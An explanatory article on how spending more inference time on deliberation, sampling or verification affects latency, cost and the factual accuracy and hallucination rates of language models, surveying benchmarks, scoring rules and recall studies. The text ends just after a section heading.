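# Trading response speed for factual reliability in language models

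## Response time, inference compute and factual reliability

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text and answers questions by producing more text. It can answer at once, or it can first write out its reasoning, compare several answers, or check an answer and look things up. The extra work uses more inference compute, the computation a trained model does to answer a question. Test-time scaling means using more inference compute in the hope of better answers. The drawback users notice first is latency, the time they wait for an answer. People also have to choose between answering quickly and answering well, and psychologists usually describe this choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until there is enough to respond.

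### How a model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes as small units of text. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Gschwind's *AI*, an article on the economics of running models, divides answering into two phases. In the first, known as prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single step, because all the tokens are already there and the hardware can process them in parallel. In the second, the model generates one token at a time, adding each to the text it uses to generate the next. It must finish each token before starting another, so longer responses take more time.

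Deliberation (vendors say "thinking" or "reasoning") is text that a model writes for itself before its final answer. It also takes time because the model generates it one token at a time, like the rest of its output. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a reasoning model simply as one that outputs such an intermediate trace, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. OpenAI's developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

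A model that generates 100 tokens a second takes 3 seconds to write a 300-token answer. If it first writes 3,000 tokens of deliberation, the response takes 33 seconds. With 30,000 tokens of deliberation, which is within OpenAI's range, the user waits about five minutes for the same answer.

### The parts of the wait

Generation is usually the largest part of such a wait but not the only one. A rough formula is

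latency ≈ time to first token + (tokens generated ÷ tokens per second) + time spent waiting for tools.

The time to first token is mainly prefill, plus any work the service does before the model starts to write. For example, a chatbot may have to decide whether a question needs a web search. Usually a separate small model does this, and it has to process the whole prompt again. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), describes adding special tokens to the end of the prompt so that the main model does these tasks itself. The main model reuses the prefill it has already done, so the first token reaches the user sooner.

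Tools add a different kind of delay. When a model searches the web, it stops generating until the results come back, then has to process them before continuing. The wait for results depends on the search service and the pages, so a faster model does not shorten it. When one search depends on the results of another, they have to run in sequence and their delays add up.

The first token a model generates is not always visible to the user. If its reasoning is hidden, the model in the example above may start generating almost immediately but show nothing for 30 seconds. For applications where this matters, OpenAI suggests asking the model for a short preamble, which makes the wait more tolerable but doesn't make the answer arrive any sooner.

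### Tokens, money and seconds

Using more tokens usually takes more time and money, but not always. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and OpenAI bills hidden deliberation as output even though the customer never receives the text. A setting that reduces output can therefore raise the bill if it makes the model read more. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at different amounts of deliberation on tests that included agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. On tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, the model needed an average of 21.5 calls with deliberation switched off, against 5.4 at the low setting. It also cost 4.58 times as much, mostly because each call processed a growing record of the earlier ones.

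Money and seconds diverge too. To put them on one scale, Sun and colleagues add to the bill a charge for the user's time:

total cost = bill + *w* × *N* ÷ (3,600 × *r*),

where *N* is the number of tokens generated, *r* the tokens generated per second, and *w* the mean US hourly wage of $33.54. At 100 tokens a second, the 3-second answer costs about 3 cents of waiting and the 33-second answer about 31 cents. On a test of command-line work, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost of GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, at each setting they compared. They also tried a policy that starts with little deliberation and repeats the task with a lot only after a failed check. Compared with running the model at its extra-high setting throughout, the policy cut the bill by 4.8% but the total cost by 19.5%.

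The formula is crude because it leaves out prefill and tool delays and values every second at the full wage, even if the user spends the time on something else. But comparing options by tokens or dollars alone can still lead to the wrong choice for a user waiting at the screen, even when waiting is valued at much less.

### Three ways to spend inference compute

Deliberation lengthens a single response. Its tokens follow one another, so compute and waiting time rise together.

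Sampling means asking the model the same question several times and choosing among the answers. The simplest way to choose is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the most common answer. The samples do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. *ThreadWeaver* (2025), a paper on parallel reasoning, therefore measures latency by the number of tokens in the longest chain that must be generated in sequence. By that measure, five parallel samples take as long as the longest of the five.

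Verification is computation that checks a proposed answer by rereading it, running a test or comparing it with a document. A check must come after the answer, but several checks of the same answer can run in parallel.

The comparison of options below is for the same model generating 100 tokens a second, excluding prefill and tools. Compute is the number of tokens generated, relative to a direct answer.

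| Approach | Tokens generated | Wait | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer of 300 tokens | 300 | 3 seconds | 1× |
| 3,000 tokens of deliberation, then the answer | 3,300 | 33 seconds | 11× |
| Five parallel samples of 300 tokens | 1,500 | about 3 seconds | 5× |
| Direct answer, then a check of 300 tokens | 600 | 6 seconds | 2× |

The ranking of two methods can depend on whether they are compared by tokens or by time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer deliberation with majority voting on a set of mathematics problems. Longer deliberation reached a given accuracy with fewer tokens, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier work on allocating inference compute for largely ignoring latency and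 counting only tokens. It accounts for tokens and latency separately when choosing a method for each question.

Parallel sampling is fast only when there is spare hardware. *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a study of reasoning models on small local devices, finds it most attractive when processors would otherwise be partly idle. On a busy server, the extra samples compete with other users' requests.

Products mix the three. Deliberation often includes checking. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) examined the visible reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, and found that it typically re-examined an interim solution, sometimes many times, before answering. OpenAI sells a "pro" mode that does more model work per answer and bills for all of it. Within that mode, the customer can set the amount of deliberation separately.

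### Reasoning effort settings

The usual way to control this trade-off is reasoning effort, a setting that makes a model deliberate more or less. In late November 2026, OpenAI's levels were none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though individual models supported only some of them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejected requests for no reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels from low to max. Moonshot AI offers low, high and max for Kimi K3. Other developers use numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Thinking effort* describes a continuous scale for its Inkling model, from 0 up to but not including 1. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the prompt format of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which contains an effort value between 1 and 100.

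The same effort level does not mean the same thing on every model. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, notes that Kimi K3 treats medium effort as high, while Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5.

The effort setting also doesn't fix a number of tokens. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and states in *Steering thinking* that no level guarantees any deliberation on a particular request. A hard limit on output is a separate control. If an OpenAI model reaches that limit while still deliberating, the customer pays for the tokens but receives no visible answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, which would take more than four minutes to generate at 100 tokens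 a second. Effort can also affect more than deliberation. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort in its programming tool affects how many files the model reads and how much it verifies.

Models must be trained to follow such a setting because standard reasoning training does not reward brevity. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. In the method used for DeepSeek-R1, as Raschka describes it, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the reasoning itself earns nothing. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer therefore earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 had difficulty keeping its reasoning within a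 limit stated in the prompt.

Developers have since added a signal about length, in several ways:

- The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), on two open-weight models from OpenAI, describes training them to respond to a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. A higher level makes the average deliberation longer.
- *K2-V2* (2025) reports teaching three levels by example. Its developers generated sample responses with the larger gpt-oss model and trained their own model to imitate them, with a different marker for each level.
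- The DeepSeek-V4 developers trained separate specialist models under different penalties for length and then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' outputs. Its top mode also inserts an instruction to be as thorough as possible.
- Inkling, as Raschka explains in notes on the model, receives its effort level in a system message, and during training each token carries a cost.
- Kimi K3's training, according to Sun and colleagues, penalized attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem. Alibaba's Qwen3 does without a learned signal and enforces its budget by cutting the deliberation off while the model is running.

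All of these training methods control length. Sun and colleagues conclude that nothing in such training guarantees a better result on any individual question at a higher setting, and Thinking Machines Lab gives its customers much the same warning. It is less clear how well models match their deliberation to the difficulty of a question. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. The K2-V2 developers saw a wide spread of lengths at high effort, which they took as a sign that the model adjusts somewhat to difficulty. But Sun and colleagues found that on tasks a model could solve at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, and concluded that effort works more like a multiplier than a ceiling. Both observations could be true, since a model may use fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones and still use far more than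 the easy ones need.

### Factual questions and their three outcomes

The clearest test of what a model knows is a closed-book question, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents. The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or decline to answer (abstain), for example by saying "I don't know". Accuracy is the share of all questions, including those it abstains on, that the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly.

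Accuracy alone does not show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. If one model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and another gets 45 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 40, the first is more accurate but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Which is more reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and anyone designing a scoring rule has to decide that.

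*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-weight models, gives results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that scores accuracy and the avoidance of hallucination separately. The family's 375B-A23B model scored much higher than all three closed commercial models in the comparison on avoiding hallucination, but lower than all three on accuracy.

Much of the evidence for test-time scaling comes from mathematics and programming, and there are good reasons to expect factual recall to behave differently. A model that has not stored the sum of the first hundred odd numbers can work it out, then check the result by a second method. Programs can be checked by running them. But if a model did not learn a minor botanist's date of birth in training, it cannot derive the date by reasoning for longer, and a closed-book model has no outside source to check a guess against. Extra time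 may still help a model retrieve a date it has stored, or notice that it is guessing and abstain, but these effects are separate from working out an answer, and success at algebra is not evidence for either.

The training recipe is a further reason for caution, because its automatic rewards came from mathematics and code, where a machine could check the answer. The habits that make up deliberation, such as trying another route and correcting a slip, therefore developed on problems where they help. Comparisons between models also hint that reasoning and factual recall are partly separate abilities. In results Raschka collected at Inkling's release, Inkling scored 43.9 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, and GLM-5.2 scored 38.1. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GLM-5.2 scored 40.1 and Inkling 29.7. Some of the figures came from different test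 set-ups, and Raschka cautions against reading much into small gaps.

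## Measuring reliability at different response times

To show that a model becomes more reliable with more time, a tester needs to plot its shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions against response time. The tester keeps the model version, questions, prompt and grading the same and changes only the reasoning effort. Comparing a small, fast model with a large, slow one doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the large model may have stored more facts.

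### Drawing the curve

The tester asks every question several times at every effort level, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Repeats average out that variation but don't make up for a small set of questions. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is roughly how far the share would typically shift with a different set of similar questions. For an accuracy of 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 0.9 with 3,000. Differences between effort levels are usually more precise, because a question that is hard at one level tends to be hard at the others.

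The prompt has to allow abstention, and its wording can greatly affect how often models abstain. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) told 14 models to answer only if they were sure, and two of them declined more than 80% of the questions.

Response time should be measured until the complete answer arrives, since the first visible words may be only a preamble. The curve needs both a median and a slow-tail time for each effort level. Fronset's *How Long Will This Take?* (2026), from a company that sells automatic model selection, covers 699,136 calls to many models. The median call took 5.0 seconds, but one in ten took 51 seconds or longer. On one classification task, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was faster than Inkling Small at the median (18 seconds against 27) but slower at the 90th percentile, the time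 within which nine in ten calls finish (173 seconds against 85). Two effort levels of one model could also switch order in this way.

Some calls never finish. With a ten-minute limit, Fronset got no answer from gpt-5.4-mini on 14.8% of 2,413 attempts. Excluding these calls would bias the comparison in favor of whichever setting has the most of them. It makes sense to count them as abstentions that took ten minutes, because that is how the user experiences them.

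If the product has a fixed deadline, the tester can report the share of all questions that the model answers correctly in time. Suppose one setting answers 45% of questions correctly but takes more than 10 seconds on half of those. With a 10-second deadline, it scores 22.5%, while a setting that answers 40% correctly and always finishes in time scores 40%.

### Answering more and answering worse

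More deliberation can change the number of wrong answers by changing how often the model answers, or how often its answers are wrong. The two multiply:

hallucination rate = answer rate × error rate among answered questions,

where the answer rate is the share of questions on which the model does not abstain. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
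| Correct | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Abstained | 40 | 15 |
| Answer rate | 60% | 85% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 33% | 47% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 40% |
| Correct minus wrong | 20 | 5 |

Accuracy rises by 5 points and the hallucination rate doubles. If the error rate among answered questions had stayed at one third, 85 answers would have included about 28 errors. So about 8 of the 20 extra errors come from answering more questions, and about 12 come from the higher error rate.

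The error rate may be higher only because the model now answers questions on which it used to abstain. Suppose its results on the 60 questions it answered at low effort are the same at high effort. The other 25 then account for 5 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so the model is right on one in five of them. The totals would be identical if some right answers had turned wrong and the model had guessed better on other questions, so the tester has to compare the two runs question by question.

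Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable show a similar but smaller difference. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions on its AA-Omniscience test correctly, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. This was the highest accuracy recorded on the test at the time. The company's figures imply that wrong answers also rose, from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong answers was 43.4 for both versions.

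### Scoring that does not reward guessing

A score that counts only correct answers gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess can gain points but never lose them. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that under such scoring abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored this way. A developer who tunes an effort level for accuracy on such a benchmark has a reason to prefer the setting that guesses more.

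The remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c*, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

from answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence *t*, Kalai and colleagues set

*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which is a slip.)

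In the example, high effort scores 5 points more than low effort when there is no penalty for wrong answers, and 15 points less when the penalty is one point each. At a penalty of 3 points, low effort scores −20 and high effort scores −75, so a model that declined every question would beat both. The two settings tie at a penalty of a quarter of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the same as the one-in-five success rate. High effort is therefore better only for someone who would want an answer with a 20% chance of being right.

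Kalai and colleagues also want the threshold written into the instructions for each question. If the penalty is secret, the choice of penalty can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores best. If the threshold is stated, the tester can raise *t* and check whether the model gives fewer and more accurate answers. Doing this at each effort level would distinguish a model that is poor at estimating whether its answers are correct from one that is bold by default. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does in a given application. The scheme is still coarse, because it penalizes a date that is off by a year as much as a dangerous drug dose.

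### The main factuality tests

Most closed-book tests use short questions with one checkable answer. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions on subjects from geography to TV shows, hard enough that GPT-4o answered fewer than half correctly. They left open whether models that give more accurate short answers also give more accurate long ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) was made to address wrong reference answers and an unbalanced selection of questions in the original, and keeps 1,000 cleaned-up questions. In Raschka's comparison, Inkling and GLM-5.2 both scored below 45 on it, so at least some capable open-weight models still miss more than half.

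FACTS Parametric is the closed-book part of the four-part benchmark introduced in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng et al., 2025). Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect what many users want to know, kept those that were hard for models, and required Wikipedia to support every answer. Since models have very probably been trained on Wikipedia, a miss is more likely to be a failure of recall than a fact missing from the training data. This makes the test well suited to studying response time, because extra time can only help a model recall facts it has already stored. However, the scores understate accuracy on everyday questions because the test questions were selected to be hard.

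*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) builds a penalty for errors into its score by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it abstains on every question, or if it gets half right and half wrong. A language model generated the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Only three models initially scored above 0, and the highest score was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus.

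Scores have risen a great deal since. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and asks each model every question once. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. The rounded figures imply that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore scores higher than Fable 5.1 only if each wrong answer deducts more than about half a point.

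Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard lists effort levels of the same model separately, so it can supply points for a curve of reliability against response time, although it reports tokens and cost rather than seconds. Small differences between levels mean little. In September, on the older 6,000-question version, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at high effort and 43 at extra-high. Scores like these have a standard error of about one point, so the gap could be due to chance.

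### A hallucination rate with a different denominator

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions and partial answers. In the invented example, this rate rises from 33% (20 of 60) to 73% (40 of 55), while wrong answers as a share of all questions rise from 20% to 40%.

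The published rate is a fair measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right one, but it is a poor guide to how many wrong answers users will see. It can even rise when a model improves. If the low-effort setting turned five of its abstentions into correct answers and changed nothing else, it would have 45 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 35 abstentions. Its rate would rise from 33% to 36%, although the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

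Hallucination rates are easy to misquote because their denominator is the questions a model did not answer correctly, not all questions. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) claims in its description that "GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. The post itself explains the denominator correctly, but the description reads like a statement about answers in general. If GPT-5.5 were right on 60% of questions and GLM-5.2 on 30%, those rates would mean about 34 and 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, a ratio of less than two to one.

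A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. The lowest on Artificial Analysis' September list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This means it gave a wrong answer to only 1% of the questions it didn't get right. A model that knew nothing and always said so would get 0%.

### Setting a confidence threshold

A tester can also decide when to abstain, instead of leaving that to the model, by discarding answers below a chosen confidence level. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, did this at different amounts of deliberation. They gave two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, 30 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. They cut off deliberation at budgets between 500 and 8,000 tokens, and added "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop early. They based confidence on the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its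 final answer, and accepted answers above thresholds of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

With the threshold at 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with the budget. At 0.95, the models gave few answers on a small budget, but those answers were very accurate. Larger budgets produced more answers, and accuracy sometimes fell. Accuracy here is the share of answered problems that were correct, so it can fall while the number of correct answers rises. DeepSeek-R1-32B also became more confident in its correct answers as the budget grew.

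Jurayj and colleagues then scored the results with penalties of 0, 1 and 20 points per wrong answer, which they call Exam, Jeopardy and High-Stakes odds. By the formula above, the last two correspond to thresholds of 50% and about 95%. At Exam odds, the two models improved about equally with more deliberation. At Jeopardy odds, discarding answers with confidence below 0.95 helped both models a great deal, and DeepSeek-R1-32B did much better than s1-32B at the larger budgets, a difference that was not visible from accuracy alone.

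It is unclear how far this carries over to factual questions. With only 30 problems, a single one changes the result by more than 3 percentage points. The difference between working out an answer and recalling one also applies to confidence, because longer deliberation might make a model more confident in a poorly recalled date without giving it better grounds.

### Does longer reasoning make models overconfident?

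A confidence threshold works well only if confidence tracks correctness. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

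calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in bin *i* and *N* the total.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that past some point more reasoning can make a model overconfident. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, 47 trick questions under four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. After each answer, they asked the model for its confidence between 0 and 1. They report a calibration error of 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with two or three sentences of reasoning, 0.050 with a step-by-step solution and 0.015 with the most reasoning.

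These figures cannot all be right, because the calibration error can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.49 without reasoning and by 0.245 with the most reasoning, and this halving is evidence against the argument. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. On these numbers, the model's stated confidence was of little use throughout.

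The data are also limited. Only 42% of the experiment's responses were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath note that a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is unsure. They tested a larger model only without reasoning. The study therefore does not establish how longer reasoning affects calibration, and it was not about factual recall. Anyone plotting reliability against response time can collect better evidence with little extra work by asking for a confidence level with each answer and computing the gap between confidence and accuracy at each effort level, ideally on at least hundreds of questions.

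### Errors in the test itself

The grader is usually another language model, which compares each answer with a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues compared 300 of their grader's decisions with human judgments and found two disagreements. Errors at that rate hardly matter for a difference of 20 points but could matter for a difference of one. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores on its overall index rose slightly, so it is safest to use one grader for the whole curve. Even a single grader can distort the curve if it is more lenient towards one effort level, for example because longer deliberation produces more persuasive wrong answers. Checking a sample from each level by hand would detect this.

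Wrong reference answers matter more as models get better. If 2% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers those questions correctly is marked wrong on them, which adds 2 percentage points to its measured error rate. That is a small part of a 20% hallucination rate, but a large part of the roughly 5% that Gemini 4 Carbon now reaches on AA-Omniscience.

Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. With more deliberation, a model may notice the second reading, and the grader may then mark it down for an answer that is also defensible. Cheng and colleagues avoid one common source of ambiguity by asking only about facts that don't change or by naming a date in the question.

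If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorized the answers. This would probably flatten the curve, because a model can recall a memorized answer even at low effort. Comparing scores on public and private questions helps check for this. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on its public questions were on average 0.2 points lower than on its private ones, with a correlation of 0.991. Widespread memorization would have raised the public scores relative to the private ones.

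## What a model gains by thinking before it answers

The simplest way to see what thinking adds is to compare the same model with thinking turned off and on. Thinking usually raises accuracy on questions about single facts, such as who wrote a certain book. It also turns some correct answers into wrong ones, and how the gains compare with the losses depends on the model and how its developer trained it.

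### Accuracy with deliberation off and on

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) made this comparison on two closed-book tests: TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. It switched deliberation off by forcing the model to begin with an empty reasoning block. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did the same with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can work in either mode. The table gives accuracy in percent.

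| Model | TriviaQA, off | TriviaQA, on | Natural Questions, off | Natural Questions, on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 30.7 | Ma and Hewitt |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 | Ma and Hewitt |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 | Ma and Hewitt |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.8 | 46.1 | 29.5 | 32.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.2 | 56.4 | 38.6 | 39.9 | Wang and colleagues |

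The two studies graded answers differently, so only the differences within a row are meaningful. The gains range from less than 1 point to 15, and the time required also varies widely. The deliberation of gpt-oss-20b averaged 94 tokens, which takes about a second at 100 tokens a second. Qwen3-8B's responses on TriviaQA averaged about 1,090 tokens, or 11 seconds, for a gain of 4 points.

Neither way of switching deliberation off is perfect. If a model's training included few empty reasoning blocks, it may do worse than it could when given one, which would exaggerate the gain from thinking. The gain will look too small if the model still reasons a little in its "direct" answers. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of six models, found that visible reasoning often persisted after testers had switched thinking off, and did so more on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones.

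### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

When a model gets a fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to tell these cases apart. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and used a language model to write ten questions about each. Thirteen models answered every question eight times after thinking and eight times without thinking, which gave about 4.5 million answers.

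One of the facts, taken from an article about the Scottish band Love and Money, is that three former members of Friends Again formed the band with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues give the model the article's text up to the bassist's name. In one version of the test, the model continues the sentence. In the other, it answers a question about the bassist. Thinking is turned off in both versions so that the model can't reason its way to the name.

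To test whether the model knows the fact, they take the article away. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with the other three. If *g*(*q*) is the number of correct answers to question *q* divided by the number of correct and wrong answers, then a fact is

- encoded if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the article,
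- known if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions without it.

The standard for knowing a fact is deliberately stricter, because someone who knows it should be able to state it however the question is worded. The next table groups all the facts by their results on these tests, as percentages.

| Model | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with deliberation | Encoded, not recalled | Not encoded, answered with deliberation | Not encoded, not answered |
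|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking first, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them. Thinking reduced these figures to 11% and 12%. So most of the facts these models got wrong were ones they had encoded, and thinking recovered about 60% of those. Across all the models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded.

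Larger models encode more facts, but their recall does not keep up. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor answered fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest. The share that were encoded but not recalled, even when the model thought before answering, rose from 13% to 32%.

Thinking before answering helped most with the facts that models were worst at recalling directly. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, against 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular facts. GPT-5 also did 9 points worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and thinking cut the gap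 to 2. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognize answers they could not produce.

Models trained to deliberate gave the right answer in more of their eight attempts at the same question. This increase in consistency counts against the explanation that deliberation simply makes answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often. A model might also infer the answer from other facts, but Calderon and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause of the gain, because the facts need no chain of reasoning and the gain is concentrated on facts the model had encoded. They admit that this doesn't rule inference out, since a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts from which it could infer it.

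The 95–98% figure covers facts from Wikipedia, which Calderon and colleagues chose because developers are likely to train on it, so it isn't the share of all facts that these models have stored. The text of an article may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to pick answers that were hard to guess. The gains of 15 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 points for GPT-5 slightly overstate their net gains, because the table still counts a fact as recalled directly if the model fails to recall it when it deliberates. The study also cannot show whether deliberation makes a model more willing to say it doesn't know, because *g*(*q*) leaves out abstentions.

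Stronger models have since succeeded GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the newest in the study. The gain from reasoning may shrink as models get better at recalling facts directly. It will also be harder to measure in models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which cannot run with reasoning off, so testers can only compare lower effort with higher.

### Answers that repeated direct attempts do not reach

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how deliberation helps recall. They tested three models that can run with deliberation on or off (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B) on two sets of 1,000 questions. One set was SimpleQA Verified, and the other came from EntityQuestions, whose questions are built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

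Their main measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question *n* times and *c* of the answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that a random choice of *k* answers contains no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is 19%. Averaged over all questions, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

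Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question. Deliberation beat direct answering at every number of samples *k* for all three models, often by more at high *k*, and in some cases it nearly doubled pass@*k*. If deliberation only made fairly likely answers more likely, direct answering would have caught up as *k* grew, because it would eventually have produced the same answers. Deliberation therefore produced some correct answers that direct answering practically never would.

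A user who receives one answer benefits only from the gain at *k* = 1, which was smaller in many cases. Lucky guesses can also raise pass@*k*, for example when a question asks for a year and the model tries many. This is less of a concern for the EntityQuestions results, because Gekhman and colleagues chose kinds of question with many possible answers.

The gain does not seem to come from breaking complicated questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only a single fact, and deliberation did not help the rest more than it helped these. This is weak evidence because there were few complicated questions, but it agrees with what Calderon and colleagues found.

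### Extra computation without content

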